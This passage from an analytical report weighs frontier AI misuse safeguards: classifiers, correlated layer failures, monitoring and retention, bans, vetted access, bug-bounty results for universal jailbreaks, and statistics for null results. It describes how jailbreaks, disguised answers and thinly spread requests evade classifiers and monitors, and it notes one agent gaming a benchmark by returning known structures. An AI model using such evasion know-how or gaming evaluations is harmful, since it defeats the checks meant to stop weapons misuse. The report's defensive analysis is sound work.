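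At launch, Anthropic also silently lowered the quality of answers about training frontier language models. After strong objections, it stopped doing this and began openly sending those requests to Opus 4.8 instead. The open switch is fairer to legitimate users, who might otherwise mistake a deliberately poor answer for the model's best work. But attackers can also see immediately which prompts triggered the classifier, which makes it easier to search for one that doesn't.

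Anthropic later narrowed the margin for biology. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* reports that the updated classifier triggers on many fewer harmless requests but still blocks harmful and dual-use content, along with some requests that are very likely harmless. The change could help attackers as well as biologists if some harmful requests can now pass as harmless. A safety case that relied on tests of the earlier classifier would need new tests of the updated one.

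### Why a classifier can be harder to defeat than a refusal

Wei and colleagues showed that attackers can exploit a model's competing objectives, but a classifier has only one task. A prompt that gets the model to comply won't necessarily make the request or the answer look harmless to a separate classifier, so an attacker needs a single prompt that does both.

An output classifier also checks what the model has written, regardless of how the user asked for it. Trained refusals depend mostly on the first few tokens of a reply, but an output classifier makes a new prediction at every token, so it can stop an answer that began by complying.

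To get past an output classifier, attackers may have to disguise the answer as well as the request, which can make the answer worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks of the kind that had defeated the first generation of classifiers. On GPQA Diamond, a set of advanced science questions, Claude Opus 4's score fell from its normal 74.2% to 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. By contrast, OpenAI's best universal jailbreak lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score on cybersecurity tasks by less than one percentage point when nothing outside the model could block it. Attackers can't count on a usable answer if they have to disguise it, although the gap between the two attacks suggests that they could find disguises that do less damage.

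Classifiers are also easier to update. Changing what a model refuses means retraining the model, which can affect its other abilities. A developer can retrain a classifier without changing the model, as Anthropic did while Fable 5 was suspended. Repairs outside the model also helped against OpenAI's best universal jailbreak. The safeguards running at the time cut Sol's success rate on the cybersecurity tasks under this jailbreak to 10.0%, and further mitigations reduced it to zero. The zero rate applies only to this jailbreak, which OpenAI had already studied.

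None of these advantages makes a classifier secure. Nasr and colleagues broke separate filters as well as trained refusals, and mismatched generalisation can affect a classifier too. Developers prefer small classifiers because they cost less to run, but a small classifier may fail to interpret a disguised request that the larger model it guards can interpret. When Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes, the larger ones were consistently better at catching jailbreaks. Larger input classifiers also lost less accuracy on unfamiliar attacks.

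Activation classifiers offer a way around this problem because they draw on the larger model's processing of the request. On about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teaming, an activation classifier that read every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 let through about 1.4% of attacks. It nearly matched a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged harmless scientific requests more often. Anthropic argues that internal states are much harder to manipulate than a model's final answer. This is plausible, but the 7,000 exchanges were a fixed collection, so the test could not measure how well an activation classifier would perform against people trying to defeat it.

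### Whether the layers multiply

In the first automated test, 86% of attacks got past refusal training and 4.4% got past the whole system. The classifiers therefore missed about 5.1% of the attacks that the model would have answered (0.044 / 0.86). This result doesn't show that the layers fail independently, or that a developer can estimate the strength of any system by multiplying their failure rates.

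The calculation doesn't support that conclusion. The 5.1% is 4.4% divided by 86%, so multiplying it by 86% would give 4.4% however closely the failures were related. Testing independence also requires the classifiers' miss rate on the 14% of attacks that refusal training stopped. If that rate was also 5.1%, removing refusal training would have raised the attack success rate only from 4.4% to 5.1%. If the classifiers would have missed all of those attacks, it would have risen to 18.4%. The published figures are compatible with either result, so we can't tell from them how much refusal training adds to a system with classifiers.

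In a sample of prompts from Anthropic's bug bounty, about 16% drew harmful answers from a model without safety training. The rate was probably this low because the testers had changed the questions so much to avoid the safeguards. Refusal training reduced it to about 14%, adding an input classifier reduced it to 2%, and adding an output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. Refusal training therefore stopped only about one in eight of the prompts that would otherwise have worked, and the two classifiers together stopped about 27 in 28 of the rest. These were the strict prototype classifiers, so a practical system might do less well. The sample may also understate the effect of refusal training, because the testers were trying to get past classifiers, and prompts that look harmless to a classifier may be unlikely to provoke a refusal.

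OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 give more direct evidence about whether input and output checks fail independently. They show how much high-risk content the company's monitoring system caught in prompts, in answers and overall, on a deliberately difficult set of examples. The overall figure is higher than the other two, so it presumably counts a case as caught if either check flagged it. This table converts the results into miss rates and adds what the overall miss rate would be if the two checks failed independently.

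| Field | Missed in prompts | Missed in answers | Expected overall if independent | Actual overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 12.3% | 10.3% | 1.3% | 5.2% |
| Cybersecurity | 25.1% | 20.2% | 5.1% | 19.4% |

In both fields, the actual miss rate was about four times what it would have been if misses were independent. In cybersecurity, checking prompts as well as answers reduced misses by less than one percentage point. The same system performed both checks, so it probably misclassified the same material twice. A developer therefore can't assume that two checks fail independently just because its system diagram shows them as separate steps.

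Classifiers that work in different ways seem to overlap less. Cunningham and colleagues measured how similarly pairs of classifiers ranked jailbreak attempts. An activation classifier and a separate classifier agreed less than two separate classifiers did, and combining the first pair stopped more attacks than either classifier did alone. The researchers chose the best weights for each pair using the same data they used to measure success, which may slightly exaggerate the gain, but equal weights did almost as well.

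Even these two classifiers had the same training data and written rules. If the rules omitted a dangerous subject, both would probably miss it. Software faults can also disable several layers at once. Cunningham and colleagues report that bugs in the surrounding infrastructure created effective jailbreaks during testing. OpenAI trains its refusals separately from its classifiers to reduce shared failures, but its published results don't show how well this works.

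Attackers can also make the layers fail together by looking for prompts that defeat all of them. Sharma and colleagues included some prompts designed to get past classifiers, but no attacker could revise them after seeing how the system responded. The 4.4% is therefore an average over a fixed set of prompts, and attacks aimed at the particular classifiers in use may succeed much more often. In *STACK* (2025), an attack designed for layered pipelines succeeded 71% of the time, while an earlier attack never succeeded.

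If the measured rates did hold, the invented attacker from the earlier examples, who needs 200 answers, would spend about 4 hours on evasion at an 86% success rate and one attempt a minute, and would have a 5.9% chance of completing the project. At a 4.4% success rate, the attacker would spend about 76 hours and have a 3.8% chance. The chance without AI is 0.50%, so blocking alone would remove about two-fifths of the uplift, and much less if the attacker found one technique that worked repeatedly. But an attacker who had to keep searching would also make more than 4,300 failed attempts. A classifier would stop most of these, making them visible to the provider.

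## What monitoring, bans and access controls add

An account that sends 4,300 failed requests for help with a weapon should be much easier to spot than one that sends a single odd question. A classifier that judges each exchange separately can't use that difference, so providers keep records of what users do and look for patterns across conversations.

### Why long projects are easier to catch

OpenAI designed the safeguards for GPT-5.6 around how it expects attackers to work. In biology, it expects them to probe persistently for dual-use information and troubleshoot repeatedly, and it expects frequent refusals or bans to slow them considerably.

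In cybersecurity, OpenAI concentrates on three disasters: a breach of industrial control systems, a flaw that lets an attack spread by itself through widely used software, and a multi-billion-dollar intrusion into international banking systems. It thinks existing groups lack the skills, resources or time for such operations, and that a model could help them substantially only over dozens to hundreds of turns. OpenAI argues that if each turn needed its own jailbreak, the effort required of the attacker would rise exponentially.

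The effort needed to complete a task grows exponentially with the number of turns only if failure sends the attacker back to the start. Suppose each turn gets past the safeguards 95% of the time. An attacker who can retry blocked turns needs about 105 tries to complete 100 turns. If the attacker lost the account and all the work done so far whenever a turn was blocked, only about one run in 170 would complete all 100 turns. Real attackers fall between these cases, since they can save their work before they lose an account. The exponential growth therefore comes from the penalty for being caught, which refusal training can't impose.

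An attacker with a universal jailbreak doesn't need a new technique at each turn and avoids most of the blocked turns. But every request still has to go through the provider's system, where a later review may detect it. This table uses invented rates to show the attacker's chance of staying undetected if a monitor has the same small chance of catching each harmful exchange.

| Harmful exchanges | Monitor catches 1% of them | Monitor catches 5% of them |
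|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 77% |
| 50 | 61% | 8% |
| 200 | 13% | 0.004% |

Even a weak monitor would catch most long projects, but it would miss most short ones. This is the best argument for OpenAI's emphasis on many steps. But it depends on the monitor having an independent chance of detecting misuse in each exchange. If a universal jailbreak disguises every exchange in the same way, a monitor that misses the first may miss all 200. If half of such jailbreaks completely evaded the monitor, at least half of the attackers using them would go undetected, however long their projects lasted.

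A project with many turns can also be over quickly. Biological work takes weeks or months because people must do each step in a laboratory, which leaves time for a review that takes days. An AI agent can take hundreds of turns without waiting for anyone. OpenAI tests whether its models can turn known software flaws into working exploits within two or six hours. Against an attack that fast, a monitor that reports the next morning would mainly help the investigation. The need for many turns is therefore a much stronger reason to rely on slow safeguards in biology than in cybersecurity.

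### Reviewing conversations after the answer

Later review can be more accurate than a real-time classifier because the provider has time to use a larger, slower model. Anthropic uses this offline monitoring to find jailbreaks in use and to measure how often new ones appear. It also planned to run its monitors on the systems that bug bounty participants attack, which would show how many successful jailbreakers the monitors detect. A safety case needs that figure, but the company's 2025 safeguards report doesn't include it.

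OpenAI has published detection figures for individual pieces of text. In an early test, red-teamers attempted six new tasks that stand in for creating novel biological threats, and OpenAI reports that its safeguards caught 93.5% of the key prompts. But neither its GPT-5.6 system card nor Anthropic's report gives the share of malicious users caught, how long it takes to catch them, or how many return. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether someone whose project needs 200 answers would be stopped after 3 or after 150.

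A provider can find patterns only in records it has kept. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has retained prompts and answers from its most capable models for 30 days, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. One reason it gives is that some attackers send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will work. The whole series stands out, even though each variation may look unremarkable by itself. By default, no employee can read the conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can see them through a controlled process, for example after an automated system flags possible harm, and a tamper-proof log records each access.

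A thirty-day retention period is short compared with a weapons project that takes months. An attacker could spread suspicious requests thinly enough that no single month stood out, though this would slow the project down. Anthropic can keep conversations that its systems flag for longer, so detection depends heavily on whether the first few requests trigger a flag.

Many business customers objected to the rule. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports that it overrode earlier agreements under which Anthropic kept none of their data. Anthropic backed away from the rule in September after customers complained that it made the models hard to use with sensitive information (Willing, 2026, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*). OpenAI had announced a system in August that would monitor for safety without retaining customers' prompts and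 answers.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the replacement. Customers can store the records in their own cloud accounts, where Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic. These systems send warnings directly to the customer, whose staff decide what to do. No Anthropic employee has to review the warnings. This should work well when an outsider has stolen a bank's credentials, because the bank wants to catch the thief. It would work badly if the customer were the attacker, so the arrangement depends on Anthropic choosing eligible customers carefully.

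The new system was due to roll out in phases from autumn 2026. In the meantime, Anthropic agreed to keep no data from eligible customers who use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. In the same announcement, Anthropic argues that analysing each interaction separately and then discarding it is not enough to detect the most sophisticated misuse. By that reasoning, Anthropic accepted weaker monitoring of these customers for several months to keep their business.

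Selling a model through other companies' clouds can also make bans harder to enforce. Anthropic's 30-day rule covers Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, but Anthropic says the retained data stays with Amazon or Google. If a user banned from Claude's website returned through one of these services, different companies would hold the records that could connect the two accounts. Anthropic's safety policy requires it to document how its safeguards work in partners' environments, but it withheld that documentation as confidential from the public version of its 2025 report.

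### Bans and the price of a new account

When an account's behaviour crosses a risk threshold, OpenAI may subject it to more thorough automated review and sometimes human review. Warning signs include repeated attempts to chain software exploits or to get practical help with a biological threat. The company can then watch the account more closely, block a wider range of its requests, restrict the capabilities it can use, or suspend or ban it. OpenAI concedes that this is a coarse tool, because defenders and biologists sometimes behave the same way as attackers.

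The protection a ban gives depends on how hard it is to get another account. In the invented example of an attacker who needs 200 answers, ten bans that each caused a two-day delay reduced the chance of success from 3.25% to 1.19%. If each new account took only an hour to set up, the chance would still be 3.05%. Requiring phone numbers, payment cards or identity documents can make new accounts harder to get, but attackers can buy or steal them. A provider can also look for signs that a new account belongs to someone it has already banned, such as reuse of the same jailbreak.

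Attackers may also hide among the users of another company's product. Many businesses build applications on OpenAI's models, and a thousand people may use a model through one business account. OpenAI lets these businesses attach a safety identifier to each request so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the others. If a business doesn't supply identifiers, OpenAI has to either act against everyone on the account or leave the attacker with access.

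Bans also come too late to stop someone who needs very little, as the GAO tests showed. Anthropic acknowledges that its protection is weaker against such threats.

### Patching reported jailbreaks

Patching makes a jailbreak stop working for everyone, including people the provider has never identified. To test patching, Anthropic split about 16,000 prompts from its human red-teaming into an earlier and a later half. It had a language model write many variations of the earlier attacks and trained a classifier on them. The success rate of the later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%.

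Creating the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another hour or two, although deploying it could take days. The patch also made the system worse for legitimate users, raising false positives on a set of advanced biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%.

The result shows that a patch can stop attacks that weren't in its training data, but it probably overstates the effect on a determined attacker. The people who wrote the later prompts were still attacking the old system, so none of them had tried to get around the patch. Anthropic expects that some attacks will get past this kind of defence entirely. It estimates that adjusting a classifier can often be done in 1 to 10 days, while a more basic weakness could take weeks or months to fix.

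Based partly on these results, Anthropic expects highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. This forecast depends on how often such jailbreaks appear and how quickly the company fixes them. If each one stayed usable for five days, new ones would have to appear no more than once every 25 to 50 days for the forecast to hold. The company pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks, but it can't start fixing one that its users keep secret and the company's monitors miss.

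If working jailbreaks were available only occasionally, attackers who need advice on each experiment as the results come in would have to wait for the next one every time. This would hinder an attacker much less if they knew all their questions in advance and could ask them in a single day. Patching therefore protects best against projects that need help repeatedly over a long period, which OpenAI and Anthropic consider the most likely kind.

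### Access for vetted users

A provider that knows who a user is and where they work can make distinctions that a classifier can't. It can block a request from the public and allow the same request from vetted users.

The clearest example is Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model but differ in their safeguards and in who may use them. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer, to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. Forrester lists the US government and approved biology researchers among Mythos 5's other users. The case for offering Fable 5 to everyone therefore can't rest on the model lacking Mythos 5's abilities.

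OpenAI runs separate programmes for cybersecurity and biology. Individuals can join the cybersecurity programme by verifying their identity, and organisations can apply for their teams. Its members get more help with work such as analysing malware and checking whether a flaw is real, but they must turn on stronger account security to keep access to the most capable cybersecurity models. The biology programme is for organisations only, and OpenAI reviews both the institution and its intended use. OpenAI still monitors members of both programmes and blocks the highest-risk requests.

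Governments have begun to rely on such arrangements. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* describes the UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use trusted access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to detect outbreaks earlier and develop vaccines faster. Without a separate tier, the companies would have to set the same limits for the lab and for anonymous users, which would either hinder the lab or give anonymous users the same help.

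Vetting happens before access, so it can stop an attacker who needs only one answer. It also gives attackers a reason to steal vetted accounts. In 2025, Anthropic thought attackers were unlikely to exploit its exemptions, because it vets users by hand, imposes security requirements and watches for leaked credentials. In 2026, Anthropic reported that some of the misuse it had seen involved stolen credentials from business customers, which are hard to detect without monitoring traffic. It did not say that any of those customers had exemptions, but the thefts show why vetting can't replace monitoring.

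Identity checks also have practical limits, as Anthropic found when it had to suspend Fable 5 for everyone. A company can check a few hundred organisations by hand, but checking everyone who uses a public chatbot would be slow, expensive and intrusive.

### Rebuilding restricted biological tools

Biologists also use specialised AI tools, for instance to design proteins, and some developers restrict access to these because they could help someone engineer a pathogen. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes tiers of access based on each tool's risk, with criteria for deciding which users are legitimate and methods for verifying them. The plan would lose much of its value if someone without access could have an AI agent build a copy of a restricted tool.

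*ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, October 2026), a study by AISI and SecureBio, tested whether coding agents could do this. The researchers gave four agents the training data for a published tool and either the abstract or the full text of the paper about it. Each agent had 12 hours, one graphics processor and no internet access. The researchers then compared one function of the rebuilt tool with the same function of the original. In this table, each figure is the average of three attempts with the full paper, and 100% means the copy matched the original's score.

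| Tool | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Kimi K3 | Qwen3.8-2.4T | Average cost of an attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-source tool for designing molecules | 100.7% | 99.5% | 99.2% | 99.9% | $12.73 |
| ProteinMPNN, which designs protein sequences | 109.5% | 90.5% | 92.0% | 76.7% | $19.22 |
| RFdiffusion3, which generates protein structures | 22.8% | 99.6% (invalid) | 0.0% | 18.2% | $31.24 |

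The ProteinMPNN result is the most impressive. Three of the four agents, working from a written description, did at least as well as the original developers' training code, which reached 89% when the researchers ran it for the same 12 hours. Withholding detail lowered scores only a little, from an average of 92.2% across all four agents with the full paper to 84.5% with only the abstract. However, the models may have reproduced some of the answer from memorized training data, because ProteinMPNN's code has been public for years and an automated check found signs of recall in 17 of the 24 attempts.

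No agent clearly rebuilt RFdiffusion3, the most complex of the three tools. GPT-5.6 Sol got a high score, but the score is invalid because the model returned a list of known protein structures instead of training a model to generate new ones. Claude Opus 5 reached about 60% in its two best attempts, but almost all of its structures lacked a feature common in natural proteins. The original training code also didn't succeed within 12 hours, so the agents may have had too little time.

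The closed-source tool is the only one of the three that outsiders can't already download, and it got the easiest test. The score measured only whether the designs were chemically valid molecules, not whether they would have any biological effect. The study is therefore good evidence that keeping code secret does little to protect simple tools, but weak evidence about the tools that developers have most reason to restrict.

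The agents also received the right training data, which an attacker might not have. Muthupandiyan and colleagues conclude that controls on data deserve more attention, since withholding code alone does not keep a capability under control. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black similarly warn in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that agents could help people modify or build harmful biological tools.

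These results matter less for restricted language models such as Mythos 5. The two tools the agents rebuilt need very little computing power by current standards, and nobody could train a leading language model for $20. But the study does show how one company's safeguards can fail to protect another's product. Claude Fable 5 refused the task, but Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-2.4T, which anyone can download, attempted it.

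### Open-weight models

When someone runs a downloaded model, the provider has no account to ban and no conversations to review. The developer can publish a safer version, but it can't make anyone replace the old one. Vetting users fails too, because the first person to download the weights can pass them on.

The developer's remaining options are to withhold the weights or to change the model before releasing it. In October 2026, AISI reported on open-weight protein models whose developers had left dangerous material out of the training data. It found this filtering effective and selective, but said it might not survive further training. Anyone with a downloaded copy can train it further, and no monitoring system would detect it.

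Open-weight models also limit how long the safeguards on hosted models can keep a capability away from attackers. When AISI compared cybersecurity skills, the recent open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. If it stays at four to seven months, an attacker who can't get past the safeguards on GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, could expect to download a model with similar cybersecurity skills between November 2026 and February 2027.

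Anthropic's 2025 report measures added harm relative to the tools attackers had in 2023, so the arrival of such open models would not make Anthropic's products look safer. Even a few months of delay help if defenders use the time well. OpenAI argues that GPT-5.6 is currently better at finding and fixing software flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks, which gives defenders time to repair their systems before attackers have equally good tools.

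## What bug bounties show about universal jailbreaks

A lead of a few months over open models is useful only if the hosted model's safeguards hold for that long. Anthropic and OpenAI have tested their safeguards with bug bounties, in which a company invites outsiders to attack a system and pays those who succeed.

Participants attacked refusal training together with the other safeguards, so the results can't show how long refusals would last on their own. According to Anthropic, widely known universal jailbreaks already worked on most models without classifiers, so the bounties show how much harder it becomes to find one once a developer adds classifiers.

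### Anthropic's first two tests

Anthropic ran its first bounty in 2024, on the prototype classifiers that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. It invited 405 people and counted 183 of them as active, meaning they made at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that drew detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, and gave participants two months to find one. Nobody succeeded, though Anthropic estimates that they spent more than 3,000 hours trying.

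In February 2025, Anthropic put a more usable version online for a week and let anyone attack it. The challenge had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons, and participants got automatic feedback on whether an answer was detailed enough to pass. Of the 13,960 people who tried it, 339 got past the first question. Anthropic based its main results on these 339, who together held over 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh days.

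Anthropic judged that only one of the four winners, a team of two, had a universal jailbreak. It called a second jailbreak borderline because the participant had to supply parts of the last answer and substantially rewrite the prompt for some other questions. The other two winners used several separate jailbreaks, according to *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, by HackerOne, which ran the challenge with Anthropic. The four winners shared $55,000.

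Anthropic later estimated that the winners had each needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. For the hypothetical attacker who needs 200 answers, a 50-hour delay before the first answer would lower the chance of success from 6.07% to 4.44%. That removes about 29% of the uplift, compared with about 4% for a jailbreak that takes six hours to find.

After getting seven answers, the winners still needed at least three more hours of active effort to get the eighth. If every answer took three hours, the invented attacker would lose 75 working days and be better off without AI. But the eighth question may have been unusually hard, since Anthropic had found in its earlier bounty that some questions are much easier to jailbreak than others.

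Two features of the demonstration helped the participants. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas it would try to patch a live product. The grader also gave quick feedback, and participants needed at least 40 rounds of it to pass the sixth question. A real attacker would have to try following an answer to find out whether it was right, which is much slower.

### Tests around later releases

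In May 2025, shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) opened an invitation-only bounty on updated classifiers it had not yet deployed. Participants attacked Claude 3.7 Sonnet and could earn up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak that worked across many CBRN topics. The bounty closed on 18 May, and four days later its participants moved to a new bounty on Opus 4.

Anthropic did not publish separate results for this bounty. In its safeguards report that month, it said its bounty and other red-teaming had revealed "a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks", and it had a remedy for each. Most of these jailbreaks produced badly degraded answers, but some produced better ones. The report doesn't include the hours testers spent, so outsiders can't calculate how often testers found jailbreaks.

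Anthropic also replayed successful attacks from earlier bounty testing. The older classifiers, which had withstood thousands of hours of testing without a universal jailbreak, blocked 93.1% of these attacks, and the new ones blocked 98.3%. This is encouraging, but nobody had adapted the attacks to the new classifiers. Anthropic was aiming for fewer false positives and using smaller classifiers in the live product, and warned that the deployed system might be less robust than the older results implied.

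Testers later spent over 1,700 hours trying to break the second generation of classifiers and made 198,000 attempts. They found no universal jailbreak and one high-risk vulnerability, which Anthropic describes as the lowest rate of any design it had evaluated.

Anthropic now also runs a standing bounty. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that reveals detailed information about biological threats. Participants get free access to a copy of Anthropic's most advanced model with its live classifiers. They must sign a non-disclosure agreement that forbids them to describe a jailbreak without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it. A lack of public reports is therefore not evidence that participants have found no jailbreaks.

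SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic ran an external bounty for more than 1,000 hours before Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, and that it produced no universal jailbreak. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* also attributes the 1,000-hour figure to Anthropic. The bounty was part of a larger effort. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the US government, AISI, private organisations and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards, and that none of them found a method that unlocked a wide range of cybersecurity capabilities.

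Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes breaking these safeguards as extremely difficult but not impossible. The company expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, and it thinks every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrower ones. The government learned of the Amazon researchers' bypass within three days of release, but that bypass was narrow, so it is compatible with the bounty's result.

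People can also disagree about whether a jailbreak has succeeded. When a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic examined the examples. Kovacs, an editor at SecurityWeek, reports that the company concluded that the model had not written some of the outputs and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Anthropic was judging an attack on its own product, but public information would give an attacker little help.

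In September 2026, Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. This is a weaker claim than finding no universal jailbreak, because a universal jailbreak that was hard enough to discover might not be rated critical. On Anthropic's draft severity scale, a technique scores zero for discoverability if it takes months of specialist work to find.

### OpenAI's biology bounties

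OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that got GPT-5 to answer ten biology and chemistry questions. The prompt had to work in a new chat without triggering moderation. The program also offered $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answered using several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) again offered $25,000 but reduced the number of questions to five.

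In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned the GPT-5.5 bounty into a standing private programme that also covers GPT-5.6, and doubled the reward to $50,000. None of these announcements gives results or figures for participants or hours. The non-disclosure agreement for GPT-5.5 covers all prompts, answers and findings, so a winner could not publish them. OpenAI's public safety bounty excludes jailbreaks, as Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* explains.

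The new reward is weak evidence that nobody had won the original one. OpenAI had promised $25,000 to the first person who succeeded, and 11 weeks after applications opened it was still offering a reward for GPT-5.5, now twice as large. But OpenAI may have decided to pay for more than one universal jailbreak. Even if we knew that nobody had succeeded, the result would be hard to interpret without knowing how many hours participants spent trying.

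| Test | What counted as full success | Top reward | Reported effort | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic prototype, 2024 | Detailed answers to ten questions with one jailbreak | $15,000 | 183 active participants, over 3,000 hours | No universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic public demonstration, February 2025 | Detailed answers to eight questions with one jailbreak | $20,000 | 339 participants, about 3,700 hours | One universal, one borderline, two other winners |
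| Anthropic bounty before ASL-3, May 2025 | A consistent bypass across many CBRN topics | $25,000 | None given | None given separately |
| Anthropic second-generation classifiers | A strategy that works across many queries | None given | Over 1,700 hours, 198,000 attempts | No universal jailbreak, one high-risk vulnerability |
| Anthropic standing bounty, 2026 | Detailed answers to a set of biology questions | $35,000 | None given | None given |
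| Anthropic Fable 5 bounty, 2026 | A bypass that unlocks a wide range of cyber capabilities | None given | Over 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak |
| OpenAI GPT-5, 2025 | Ten answers from one prompt, without triggering moderation | $25,000 | None given | None given |
| OpenAI GPT-5.5, 2026 | Five answers from one prompt, without triggering moderation | $25,000, later $50,000 | None given | None given |
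| OpenAI GPT-5.6, from July 2026 | A universal jailbreak that defeats a preset biosafety challenge | $50,000 | None given | None given |

### What a successful jailbreak was worth

A jailbreak can win a prize and still be of limited use to an attacker. In the public demonstration, the grader counted how many details an answer shared with typical answers from an unrestricted model. Across the eight questions combined, the answers that passed scored about 69% as high as unrestricted answers, though on one question they scored slightly higher.

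Anthropic takes the gap as evidence that many jailbreaks degrade a model's abilities, but it acknowledges that participants moved on as soon as they passed. The pass marks totalled about 63% of the unrestricted scores, so participants had little reason to aim much higher. Someone who kept going might have extracted more with the same jailbreaks.

Anthropic measured the value of one jailbreak more directly in a trial with novices. An expert red-teamer had already developed the jailbreak, so the novices did not have to look for it. The 24 participants had studied science or technical subjects but had no experience in biology. They had up to 16 hours to write a detailed plan for acquiring an infectious virus, and biosecurity specialists graded the plans. Anthropic divided the participants into three groups of eight:

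- One group had only internet search.
- One group had a model without safeguards.
- One group had a safeguarded model and a tool that applied the jailbreak for them.

The group with the unsafeguarded model did significantly better than the other two, and the group with the jailbreak did about as well as the group with internet search. The uplift model of Clymer and colleagues, however, assumes that a jailbroken answer is as good as an unrestricted one. Under that assumption, an attacker in their hypothetical example with a ready-made jailbreak would have close to a 6.07% chance of success. If the answers were no more useful than a web search, the chance would stay near 0.50%, however quickly the attacker got them.

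The trial was too small to show that the jailbreak gave no help. With eight people in each group, a standard statistical test would miss a true difference of one standard deviation about half the time. The jailbreak group also lost time to technical problems at first, so Anthropic gave them three days instead of the two the others had. The extra day should have helped them, but the lost time may have held them back.

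The evidence that the jailbreak made the model much less useful is stronger, because the unsafeguarded group's lead was statistically significant. But it covers only one jailbreak, and Anthropic warns against assuming that others have the same effect. For instance, OpenAI's best universal jailbreak barely weakened GPT-5.6 Sol when nothing outside the model blocked the jailbreak.

### How to read a null result

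Three of Anthropic's tests ended without a universal jailbreak after a stated number of hours. To work out what such a null result means, suppose that testers discover universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate of λ per hour, and that each hour's chance is independent of the others. The probability that they find none in t hours is then:

P(0) = e^(−λt)

The usual 95% upper limit is the rate at which a null result would have only a 5% chance. Setting e^(−λt) to 0.05 gives:

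λ = ln(20)/t ≈ 3/t

If participants spend 3,000 hours on a bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, the upper limit on the discovery rate is about one per 1,000 hours. If the true rate were higher, more than 95% of such bounties would have produced at least one. After 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak, the limit is about one per 333 hours.

The same method works when testers do find a jailbreak. If they find one, the upper limit is the rate at which they would have a 5% chance of finding one or none, so e^(−λt)(1 + λt) = 0.05 and λt is about 4.74.

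| Test | Hours | Finds | 95% upper limit on the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 3,000 | 0 | One per 1,000 hours |
| Public demonstration, universal jailbreaks only | 3,700 | 1 | One per 780 hours |
| Public demonstration, everyone who passed all eight levels | 3,700 | 4 | One per 404 hours |
| Second-generation classifiers | 1,700 | 0 | One per 567 hours |
| Fable 5 bounty | 1,000 | 0 | One per 333 hours |

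The Fable 5 bounty gives a looser limit than the demonstration, even though someone found a universal jailbreak in the demonstration and nobody did for Fable 5. The bounty's 1,000 hours were too few to show that Fable 5's safeguards were stronger, but the looser limit doesn't mean they were weaker. Testers would have needed about 2,340 hours without a find to match the demonstration's limit. Anthropic's additional thousands of hours of testing help, but they combine different kinds of testers, and the company's statement doesn't break down the hours.

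The first two bounties' results, no universal jailbreaks in one and one in the other, are also poor evidence that the stricter classifiers were harder to defeat. If the prototype had allowed one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, there would still have been a 44% chance of finding none in 3,000 hours.

To estimate how many universal jailbreaks outsiders will find after release, a developer has to multiply the rate by the hours they will spend. Users of the public demonstration spent a total of over 10,000 hours in one week. At a rate of one per 1,000 hours, they would find about ten universal jailbreaks, and at one per 333 hours, about thirty. The true numbers could be far lower, since these rates are upper limits. But to lower the limit to one per 10,000 hours, testers would have to work for about 30,000 hours without finding one.

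### Why the discovery rate is not constant

The demonstration gives a way to check the assumption of a constant rate. Assuming participants spread their effort evenly over the week, they spent about 2,640 hours in the first five days without a success. If Anthropic had stopped then, it would have reported an upper limit of one success per 880 hours. Over the next two days, in about 1,060 hours of effort, four participants passed all eight levels, which is a rate of one per 264 hours, more than three times the limit.

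If the success rate had been constant, the chance of all four successes coming in the last two of the seven days would have been (2/7)⁴, or about 1 in 150. Anthropic announced the prizes on the third day, which may have attracted more effort. Even if we count only the five days from then on, the chance would have been (2/5)⁴, or about 1 in 39.

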